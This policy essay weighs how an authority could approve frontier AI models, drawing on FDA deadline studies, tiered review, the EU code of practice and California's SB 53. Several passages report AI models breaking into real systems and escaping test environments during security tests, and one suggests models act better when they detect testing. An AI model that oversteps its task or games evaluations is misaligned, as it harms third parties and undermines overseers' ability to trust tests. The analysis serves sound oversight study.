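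The FDA's high approval rate for new drugs doesn't prove that it is lenient, because companies abandon many drugs that do badly in trials before applying for approval. The release of GPT-5.6 in July is similarly hard to judge, because OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks with officials. If those changes fixed serious problems, the officials' review did some good even though the model was released.

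A better check would be to change what reviewers see and find out whether their decision changes. An outside team could submit models with flaws known only to the team and record how often reviewers caught them. Outsiders could also compare each model as submitted with the version released, because an authority that approved every model but often demanded repairs would still be useful.

### What the gate does before anyone applies

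Under approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell's 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?* describes it, a company must run a minimum set of experiments, and the government decides whether to permit sales based at least partly on the results. Much of the effect comes well before that decision. A drug company that knows the FDA can keep its product off the market plans its trials around the questions reviewers will ask, and so produces evidence it might never have paid for otherwise.

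A frontier developer might respond in the same way, for instance by removing dangerous biology papers from its training data because it expected its model to be tested on that material. But developers would do this only while they believed that a bad result would lead to a refusal. After watching an authority approve several doubtful models, they would have little reason to prepare for its tests.

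Carpenter and Ezell also found that drug-style approval fits AI poorly in several ways. An AI product is hard to define, and several companies may share responsibility for it, since one can train a model, another can add tools and a third can retrain it for a special purpose. The harm can also spread beyond users, whereas a drug mostly harms the people who take it. A model that wrote self-copying malware could harm people who had never used AI.

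Carpenter and Ezell's other objection, which matters most here, is that nobody can give a sensible probability for some harms from AI, or even be sure of having listed them all. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Drug reviewers, by contrast, can usually estimate from a trial how often a side effect occurs. AI reviewers who don't know what to test for will struggle to find grounds for refusal. Carpenter and Ezell still thought regulators could overcome some of these problems by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests.

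### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* comparing drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a review deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. The odds of later receiving a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

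FDA officials challenged the data, and the journal published a correction. A follow-up with more years of data, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), starts with the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once the FDA had a six-month deadline for priority drugs, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight the rate had fallen almost twelvefold. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten in 1997, the peak in approvals also moved to month ten, which is strong evidence that the deadlines caused the bunching.

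The team then followed 337 drugs that the FDA had approved between 1993 and 2007.

| Later event | Odds for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, compared with other drugs |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times |
| New black-box warning | 3.27 times |
| Withdrawal of a dosage form, such as one strength of tablet | 1.54 times (not statistically significant) |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5 in 100 ordinary drugs later received a black-box warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 15 in 100 drugs approved just before a deadline received one.

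One objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them will still be waiting when the deadline approaches. Carpenter and his colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. They also compared drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs approved at the same point in review before deadlines existed, and got similar results. They suspected that deadlines most affected the last stage of review, when officials settle the label's warnings and the plan for managing risks.

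Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the 2012 analysis left out obvious alternative causes and contained clear data errors. After making their own corrections, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's letter about the 2008 study, so they had a reason to defend the agency, but that doesn't make their data wrong. Safety withdrawals are so rare that reclassifying a few drugs can change the result greatly. In the 2008 study, the 95 per cent range for the withdrawal figure ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

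Later work by other researchers supports a smaller effect. Among new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, safety problems after approval were 1.9 times as frequent for products approved near a deadline, but less than half as frequent for products reviewed in under 200 days. The quick reviews may have gone to easier cases. Still, this suggests that a short review is less of a worry than an unfinished one that a deadline forces to end.

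Officials can also create deadlines for themselves. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that about 20 per cent of drug approvals came in a surge before the December holidays, and that those drugs had more harmful outcomes later, including deaths. They attribute this to officials trying to finish pending work before the break. A short version published by the Cato Institute under the same title describes the pattern as worldwide. An AI authority with no legal deadline could therefore still rush its decisions before a holiday or a developer's launch event.

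### What a few days of testing can establish

A short test can reveal a problem much more easily than it can rule one out. If a model fails on a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures in n runs can be roughly 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

Apollo Research ran GPT-6 Astra on one task 20,000 times without a failure, which implies a failure rate below about 1 in 6,700. At a million such tasks a day, that would still allow up to about 150 failures daily. The limit holds only if real tasks resemble the test and the model behaves the same way on them.

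AISI learned more from far fewer runs of Mythos 5. It gave the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on Fable 5. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Those nine runs were enough to establish a serious problem, but if all 43 had been clean, the true rate of such behaviour could still have been almost 7 per cent.

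Tests of ability have a similar weakness. A model that breaks into a computer has shown that it can, but one that fails may only have lacked the right tools, instructions or time. Testers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and if they do it badly, a dangerous model gets a reassuring score.

Strong models can also outgrow a test. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. In June, METR tried and failed to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI*. OpenAI made the model generally available the following month.

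A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, as Apollo suspected with Astra. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of the company's safety case, along with the possibility that models are better at acting covertly than the company believes.

A test can also overstate how badly a model would behave in ordinary use. In four security tests, Claude models broke into real systems after receiving instructions that described a simulation with no internet access. A mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. A model might behave worse when it treats a task as a simulation than it would with an ordinary customer, so an alarming result can need as much investigation as a reassuring one.

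### Relying on the developer's evidence

One of those four break-ins shows how much an approval decision can miss even when the developer is honest. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into someone else's system during a test. Anthropic released the finished model on 5 February without knowing about the break-in. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a batch of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the batch in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

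An official deciding whether to approve Opus 4.6 in February could have asked Anthropic every sensible question and still not heard about the break-in. METR was in much the same position in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that the model was unlikely to sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and other private material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but the report couldn't cover an incident that Anthropic hadn't found. The case also supports METR's January 2025 argument that testing before release isn't enough to manage AI risk, because models can be dangerous before the public gets them.

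METR's later reviews show how a correct verdict can rest on weak grounds. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

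An authority that recorded only "low risk" would have lost the most useful part of that review. If a model's limited ability is the main protection, approval becomes less reliable as models get stronger. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. But examples omitted from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but allowed publication without redactions.

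METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. The public version of the risk report described AI as speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but an official who had read only that sentence would have been too confident.

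Outsiders can't check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep rivals from learning how to speed up their own work. METR also found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full access wouldn't have settled every question.

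Safeguards can also fail without the developer noticing. The August commentary describes an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers. The company discovered the gap late and revised an earlier judgement about chemical and biological risk because of it. An authority that approved models during those months would have relied on a classifier that wasn't fully working. It could ask for proof that a classifier is running, which is easier to check than a claim about what a model would do in an emergency.

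### Results without a pass mark

Without a pass mark, reviewers have to decide how much danger is too much just when the developer is ready to launch. Executive Order 14409 doesn't set a pass mark.

Developers set their own thresholds, but they can also change them. In the same August risk report that assessed its models, Anthropic announced that it had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A revised threshold may well be clearer or better founded than the old one. But a developer whose model is approaching a threshold has an interest in where the new one is set, so an approval authority would need to set its own.

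*Certified Safe* borrows a solution from aviation. While the model is still in training, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans an experiment for each one, so they agree on what would count as success before anyone knows the final results. For example, the regulator might require that beginners using the model complete no more steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure than beginners using a search engine. Salvador says that two of the scheme's main difficulties are writing a complete list of requirements and finding experiments reliable enough to test them.

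The list would also need a rule for inconclusive tests. If METR can't measure a model's ability to work alone, an authority could treat that as a failure, order another test or ignore the result. Treating it as a failure might block a harmless model because the measuring tools were poor. Ignoring it would reward developers for submitting models that are hard to measure.

### Pressure to approve and pressure to refuse

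The 2012 deadline paper explains why an agency might choose to be on time rather than careful. A missed deadline is obvious and can be punished quickly. The FDA, for example, risked losing tens of millions of dollars in company fees. The damage from a poor decision is harder to measure and may take years to appear, if it appears at all.

An AI authority would feel this pressure more strongly. Developers would complain within days of a delay, and their customers would notice that a rival had a newer model. Officials would also remember that President Trump had put off signing even a voluntary testing order.

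The current testers have another reason to be careful, since they depend on developers for access. A developer that disliked CAISI's findings could be less helpful the next time. Gyges (2026) is harsher about METR, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is short of staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

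Despite those ties, METR published sharp criticism of Anthropic in the two months after Gyges wrote. But METR couldn't block a model's release, so Anthropic had less to lose from its criticism than from a regulator's refusal. A law could end reviewers' dependence on developers' goodwill by making access a condition of approval. Reviewers would still need the developer's help to understand a new model, and some might hope to work for the developer later.

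Fear of blame is the main pressure in the other direction. Frances Kelsey, an FDA officer, is famous for rejecting the application for thalidomide. A reviewer who approves a harmful drug may have to face its victims, while patients who suffer because a good drug came late often never know that it could have helped them. People have long argued about whether this makes the FDA too cautious. In *An FDA Report Card*, Tabarrok covers nearly 200 products from 2004 to 2012 and reports wide differences in performance between the agency's review divisions. The divisions all worked under the same law, so fear of blame doesn't affect every reviewer equally.

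Blame would probably be a weaker force in AI, at least until a disaster. If criminals attacked a hospital, investigators might never learn which model had helped them, and the developer could say that an open model would have done as well. But a frightening report can change the mood quickly, as it did with Fable 5. An approval authority would therefore most likely approve models easily for months, then abruptly refuse one after a scare. It wouldn't always be a rubber stamp, but its decisions would depend too much on the news.

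Approval could also become a rubber stamp if the government bears a heavy burden of proof. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that a draft bill from Anthropic seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Dario Amodei replied that the company could have handled the matter better. Under a law with such a high bar, a short and inconclusive review would usually end in approval, because officials would have too little evidence to block the model.

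### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The best evidence concerns who chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a randomised trial with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. AI developers that chose and paid their own auditors would create a similar conflict of interest, although AI models are much harder to measure than pollution.

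That result supports paying reviewers from a common fund and not letting developers choose them. In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu suggested using research centres whose contracts restrict outside work as assessors. These centres also don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

The Opus 4.6 case gives some support for access to raw records. Anthropic's own search had failed to find the missing incident, and it found the incident later because it was gathering transcripts for an outsider. One case can't show how often this would happen, but requiring transcripts would cost little compared with training a model. Reviewers would need software to search millions of transcripts.

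The deadline studies give moderate but disputed support for letting reviewers extend a deadline when they have found a problem and haven't finished investigating it. An authority could require written reasons and limit the length of each extension, to keep extensions from lengthening every review. Cohen and colleagues also suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year and holding back some drugs from busy periods for a second review before final approval, but they give no results from any agency that has tried either. For AI, September 2026, which had seven launches, would have been an obvious month from which to choose models for a second review.

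Published pass marks and written reasons have less direct evidence behind them. Their main advantage is that outsiders could notice when an authority ignored its own standard. The authority could publish the level of danger it will accept and still keep the test questions secret. Planting models with known flaws among the submissions would provide the missing evidence fairly cheaply, by showing how often reviewers caught the flaws.

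## Could review be sorted into tiers?

In tiered review, the depth and length of a review depend on how risky or how new a model is. An authority that handled 134 releases a year and reviewed each for 30 days would have 11 models under review at once. It would have only about two if it reviewed one release in ten for 30 days and three in ten for a week, and asked only for notice of the rest. The European Union and California already treat new, changed and similar models differently, but both let the developer decide first which category a model falls into.

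### What could trigger a deeper review

Training compute is the easiest trigger to apply because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, which gives the authority months of notice. A threshold of 10^26 operations would presumably cover a flagship such as GPT-6 Astra but could miss a small, capable model such as GPT-5.6 Luna. *Certified Safe* gives an older example of a small model outperforming a large one. Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). By late 2023, Mistral-7B, with 7 billion, beat it on a widely used multiple-choice test. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that any fixed threshold can become a poor guide to ability in this way.

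Testing what a model can do comes closer to measuring the danger. A threshold based on ability would catch Luna however cheaply OpenAI had trained it. But the threshold would miss the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users yet did well in OpenAI's routine tests. Ability can also be hard to measure, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

An authority could instead ask how much a model differs from one it has already reviewed. This test would flag Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which Google had trained further for cybersecurity. However, any mistake in the earlier review would carry over to the new one. In April 2026, for example, reviewers might have passed Claude Opus 4.7 quickly because it resembled Opus 4.6. At the time, nobody at Anthropic knew that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into someone else's system.

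If weaker safeguards triggered a full review, Mythos 5.2 would get one and Fable 5.2 would not, although they are the same model. If Anthropic had released only Fable, a new flagship would have come out without a full review. The trigger also depends on someone noticing that safeguards have weakened, and Anthropic was slow to discover the eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers.

Wider access matters because it gives more people the chance to misuse a model. A rule based on access would have covered GPT-5.6 in July 2026, when it went from about 20 partners to everyone. It would also cover any model whose developer put the weights online, a kind of release that probably deserves the deepest review. But it would not have covered Mythos 5 in June. Only a few partners had that model, and the government still put it under export controls.

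The US testing framework, by contrast, excludes open models and, according to Axios, states that nothing in it should restrict them after their release.

An authority would probably need several triggers, any one of which would be enough to require a longer review. Each extra trigger would catch more of the dangerous models but also send more harmless ones to the slowest tier.

### The EU code's lighter route

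The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains a working example of a lighter route. Developers can follow the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to a small number of companies. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters said they had assumed 5 to 15 companies and warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations might soon stop working as intended.

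Before releasing such a model, a developer must identify its risks, test for them and decide for itself whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. It must also give a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, by the day of release.

The full report can come up to 15 business days late if the office has received a shorter interim report and thinks the developer is acting in good faith. That is three weeks, close to the typical gap between one company's launches, so officials could get the full report on one model just as the next came out.

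Under the code, all versions of a model count as one model, even if they have different tools or safeguards. Anthropic could therefore cover Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in one report, as long as it explained how their safeguards and risks differed.

The lighter route is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the harm could happen, or know of any other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, though the code allows for a negligible margin of error and for small gains that add no material risk.

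A reference model must normally have completed the full assessment, and the AI Office must have the report on that assessment. In the GPT-5.6 family, for example, OpenAI could assess Sol fully and use it as the reference for Terra and Luna if neither smaller model beat Sol on the relevant tests. OpenAI would still have to justify the comparison in a report.

In return, the developer wouldn't have to arrange tests by outside evaluators, update the report every six months or publish a summary of it. This could save considerable time. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, while Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

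A model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can also serve as a reference without a full assessment, if the developer knows it well and has no reason to think it unsafe. This resembles the treatment of medical devices that were on sale before 1976. This exemption probably does little harm at the frontier, because a new flagship would score well above those older models, but it could matter more for cheap, widely used models.

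### Changes to a model already on the market

The code is stricter about deliberate changes. If a change materially undermines the developer's reasons for thinking a model's risks are acceptable, the developer must finish a new full assessment before releasing it. Such changes could include further training, extra tools and more computing power for each answer. The tool that let Gemini 3 Pro operate a computer might require a new assessment, but a small adjustment to the model's tone probably wouldn't.

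The developer also has to list the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. This is almost a change control plan in reverse, because the developer lists events that would reopen its safety case and doesn't have to predict every ability of the next version.

For its most capable models, a developer must update the report at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. The developer can skip the update if the model hasn't changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month. At the current pace of releases, the six-month rule would rarely apply to a developer's newest flagship.

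### What the EU can enforce

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, require fixes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that the Commission can demand to evaluate a model before its release in the EU and restrict its sale there. If the Commission does nothing, a developer doesn't need to wait for approval.

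These powers could speed up access. The EU had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that the Commission adopted procedural rules for evaluations in July, and that these cover access through programming interfaces.

Staff numbers limit how many models the EU can examine. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. The EU therefore has roughly as many evaluators as CAISI has staff, and probably couldn't check every developer's claim that a model was similar to an earlier one.

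Enforcement so far has mostly consisted of requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. In October the Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

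*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson said the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. The dispute does not yet show whether the lighter route works, because it concerns what happened inside the companies before release.

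### California's "substantially modified" models

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. The state's technology department must review these definitions every year, so the threshold could change as training becomes more efficient.

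California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a report no later than the day it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

Large developers must also explain how they decide when a change is substantial enough to need a new report. So when OpenAI tuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation in August 2026, OpenAI had to judge whether the change was substantial. A developer can write criteria that fit its own products, but it can also write lenient ones. Outsiders can compare its conduct with its published criteria, and the law forbids materially false statements about whether it follows them, unless the statements were reasonable and made in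 good faith.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since followed with similar frameworks. The report says California still needs stronger evaluation capacity. Without it, officials would have trouble judging whether a developer had put a change in the right category.

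An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used compute to decide when a modified model counted as new. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the threshold would initially have been 3 × 10^25 operations of retraining. Such a rule is clear, but a developer can remove a model's refusals or improve its hacking skills with far less compute.

### Tiers inside an approval scheme

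Unlike the EU code and SB 53, *Certified Safe* proposes requiring a regulator's permission both to train a large model and to release it. Developers would first consult the regulator informally and report how much compute they planned to use. Most projects would fall below 10^26 operations and need to do nothing more. The regulator could still call in a smaller model for review if it had an unusual design, a new type of input or output, or worrying projected abilities.

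A developer would have to apply for permission to train a model above the threshold. The application would describe the model, the security measures, the timetable and how the developer expected the model's abilities to grow. After training, the regulator would check the results of the agreed experiments and, if satisfied, issue conditions for the model's use.

A board of officials and independent experts would oversee most large projects, though small changes to existing models might not need this oversight. The board would choose how closely to follow each project, based partly on the developer's experience, the novelty of the design and the planned launch date. A close launch date is a poor reason for lighter scrutiny, given the disputed but worrying evidence on drugs approved just before a deadline.

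Salvador assumed that each developer released a new generation every one to two years. At that rate, three developers would bring the regulator one to three new models a year, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released 15 flagships in the past year. Some of these may be further-trained versions of an earlier model, so the regulator could perhaps treat them as small changes. If it did so too readily, most frontier models would avoid full review.

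A faster review for such versions could borrow from the EU code. The regulator would fully approve one model, agree on a set of tests, and quickly approve later versions that scored no higher on dangerous abilities and kept the same safeguards. This would suit repairs, price cuts and smaller models in the same family, but not a flagship model marketed as more capable.

### How much work tiers would save

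The example of 134 releases a year assumes a little more than twice the high count for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which allows for other developers. Let f be the share of releases that get 30 days and s the share that get seven. By Little's law, the average number under review at once is:

L = (134/365) × (30f + 7s)

If 10 per cent of releases get a long review (f) and 30 per cent get a short one (s), the average release spends 5.1 days in review, and an average of 1.9 releases are under review at once (L). Each year, about 13 releases would get a long review and 40 a short one, while the other 80 would require only notice.

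| Share with 30 days | Share with 7 days | Notice only | Models under review at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 65% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 2.6 |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 3.0 |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 4.1 |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 6.3 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 11.0 |

Doubling the share of models that get a week-long review adds less work than doubling the share that get a month-long one, even though it affects three times as many models. An authority could therefore give many week-long reviews if it were strict about which models got a month-long one.

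Ten per cent may be too low for the long tier. The 15 flagships from the three largest companies alone are 11 per cent of 134. If xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers brought the number of flagships to 30 and every flagship got a long review, the share would be 22 per cent and about 3.2 models would be under review at once, still far fewer than 11.

The length of the longest review matters just as much. If the top 10 per cent got 90 days, about four models would be under review at once. If they got ten months, there would be 12, more than if every release got 30 days.

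With about as much slack as in the earlier examples, the authority would need three review teams for the tiered system and 18 if every model got a 30-day review. At ten people a team, three teams would take up CAISI's whole staff of about 30.

Short reviews could also get stuck behind long ones. Reserving one of the three teams for the seven-day reviews would prevent this, but that team would be busy 77 per cent of the time. If submissions arrived at random, each would wait about 12 days on average before its review began. A second team for short reviews would cut the average wait to less than a day, so four teams might be a more realistic minimum.

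### Someone has to choose the tier

The calculation assumes that officials already know which tier each model belongs in. Finding out takes time, and the models that most need a long review may be the hardest to classify.

Letting developers choose their own tier adds no delay, but they have an obvious interest in choosing the lightest. The authority could discourage this by fully reviewing a random sample of notice-only releases. If it picked one in 20, it would do about four extra reviews a year and have an average of 0.3 more models under review at any time. A developer whose model was picked could face an unplanned 30-day wait, so the rule should specify whether the model could stay on sale during the review.

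Alternatively, the authority could run a short standard set of tests on every release. If the tests took two days, the average number under review would rise from 1.9 to 2.6. Even a small repair would then take two days to approve, unless the rule let developers release urgent security fixes before approval.

Salvador's scheme would settle most cases before training, when sorting wouldn't delay the release. But it would rely on planned compute and projected abilities, and the finished model might turn out quite different. Under the EU code, developers have to define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. An authority could use those estimates to have reviewers ready.

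When a test is inconclusive, putting the model in the longer tier is the safer choice, but it adds 23 days for a model that would otherwise have had a seven-day review. METR's trouble with Sol suggests that inconclusive tests could be common among the strongest models, which would raise the share of long reviews.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose any model that gained less than four points could use the fast lane. A developer that launched a model every 27 days and improved at the rate Epoch AI has recorded would gain about one point per launch. If reviewers compared each model only with the one before, the developer would never need a full review, even though its models would improve by 14 points in a year.

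If reviewers instead compared each new model with the last fully reviewed one, the developer would reach the four-point threshold about every 104 days and need three or four full reviews a year. Three such developers would together have about 0.9 models under review at once, on average.

A two-point limit would double the work. Noise would also often trigger it, since the margin of error for a single model can exceed two points. The authority would want separate limits for hacking, biology and other dangerous skills, because a general index could stay flat while one of these skills improved sharply.

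The EU code gives some protection against this drift, because a reference model must have gone through the full assessment or predate the code. But a "similarly safe" model can skip outside testing, and the code leaves unclear whether such a model could serve as the reference for the next one. If so, a developer might release several models in a row without outside testing.

### Splitting a large change

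Drift can be unintentional, but a developer might also split a large change into smaller ones on purpose. It could release a strong model with few tools, let it operate a computer two weeks later, then give it more computing power for each answer, and then offer approved customers a version with looser filters. Each step might qualify for a light review, even though releasing everything at once would have required a long one.

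The authority could count all changes to a model within 90 days as one change. It could also ask for the developer's plans. The EU code requires model reports to describe in general terms how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ. If the developer had already planned the extra tools at launch, reviewers could test the model with them from the start.

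The rule would also slow some honest developers, since many improve their products in small steps without meaning to avoid review. If it moved 5 per cent of all releases from notice to a 30-day review, it would add almost 0.6 to the number of releases under review at once. A seven-day middle tier also helps, because a developer has less reason to split a change to avoid a week's delay than a month's.

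### A minor version with a large jump

Version numbers are a poor basis for tiers. The White House asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability, even though its version number was only a small step up from GPT-5.5. A rule that required full review only for new whole-number versions would not have covered it.

Testing during training could reveal a jump before the launch date. The EU code requires developers to run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at points they define in advance, for example by compute or stage of development. In Salvador's scheme, developers would predict how a model's abilities will grow during training. A regulator could combine the two by moving any model that far exceeded its developer's predictions into the longest tier. If this happened a month before the end of training, reviewers could do much of the work early, and the launch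 might slip by only a few days.

Some jumps in capability will appear only in the finished model or after its release. The two-day standard tests would catch only some of them. GPT-6 Astra needed 41 hours to produce a working attack on the official version of a browser, so a tester with two days would have had almost no time left to investigate. Reviewers would therefore need the power to move a model up a tier partway through the review. The developer would then have to wait up to 30 more days, on short notice.

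These remedies add work, but tiers would still save a great deal of it. The table adds three of the remedies to the original example, using a 5 per cent shift to cover both drift and splitting.

| Step | Models under review at once |
|---|---|
| Original tiers: 10% get 30 days and 30% get 7 days | 1.9 |
| Add two days of standard tests for every release | 2.6 |
| Move another 5% of releases from notice to 30 days | 3.2 |
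| Add random full reviews of one in 20 remaining notice-only releases | 3.5 |

At 3.5 models, the authority would need about six teams, or 60 people. That is twice CAISI's staff but a third of what it would need to review every release for 30 days.

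## Could supervision of the developer take the place of approving each model?

Supervising the developer could remove much of the delay that approval causes, because a supervisor inside the company can start learning about a model while it is still in training. But a well-run developer can still release a dangerous model, so someone would need the power to stop a particular launch. Outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in the second half of 2026 with the companies' permission, but they did not have the power to stop a launch.

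### The case for regulating the company

Entity-based regulation places duties on a company based on traits such as how much it spends on AI, rather than on whether one of its models crosses a threshold. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

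The proposal to supervise developers bears on timing because a rule about models has to define a new model, which is hard. Under the proposal, a covered developer would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was training, storing or running. Between reports, it would also have to disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or to add a serious risk. These duties would be the same whether the developer called the result a new model, an update or a new tool, so nobody would have to decide whether Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were one case or two.

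A spending threshold also avoids a bad incentive. If finding a dangerous ability brought a model under regulation, developers would have a reason not to look for one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast drugs with banking. A manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a pill riskier after it leaves the factory, but a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail. American regulators therefore supervise many banks as institutions. A frontier model is more like the bank's product, because the developer can weaken the model's filters or let a saboteur into its monitoring system long after a regulator has approved the model.

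Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In the paper's example, one model is highly skilled at working alone but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model has that knowledge. A regulator reviewing them separately might reasonably approve both.

### Where the argument is weaker

One objection is that a developer could split its spending among several companies to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right to reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious with so few developers at the frontier.

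They have more trouble with the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to models well behind the frontier, built by companies too small for the rule to cover, and they admit they have no very good answer. Some small companies are only about a year behind, since Thinking Machines' better model of July 2026 roughly matched GPT-5. However, an approval rule limited to frontier models would miss these companies too.

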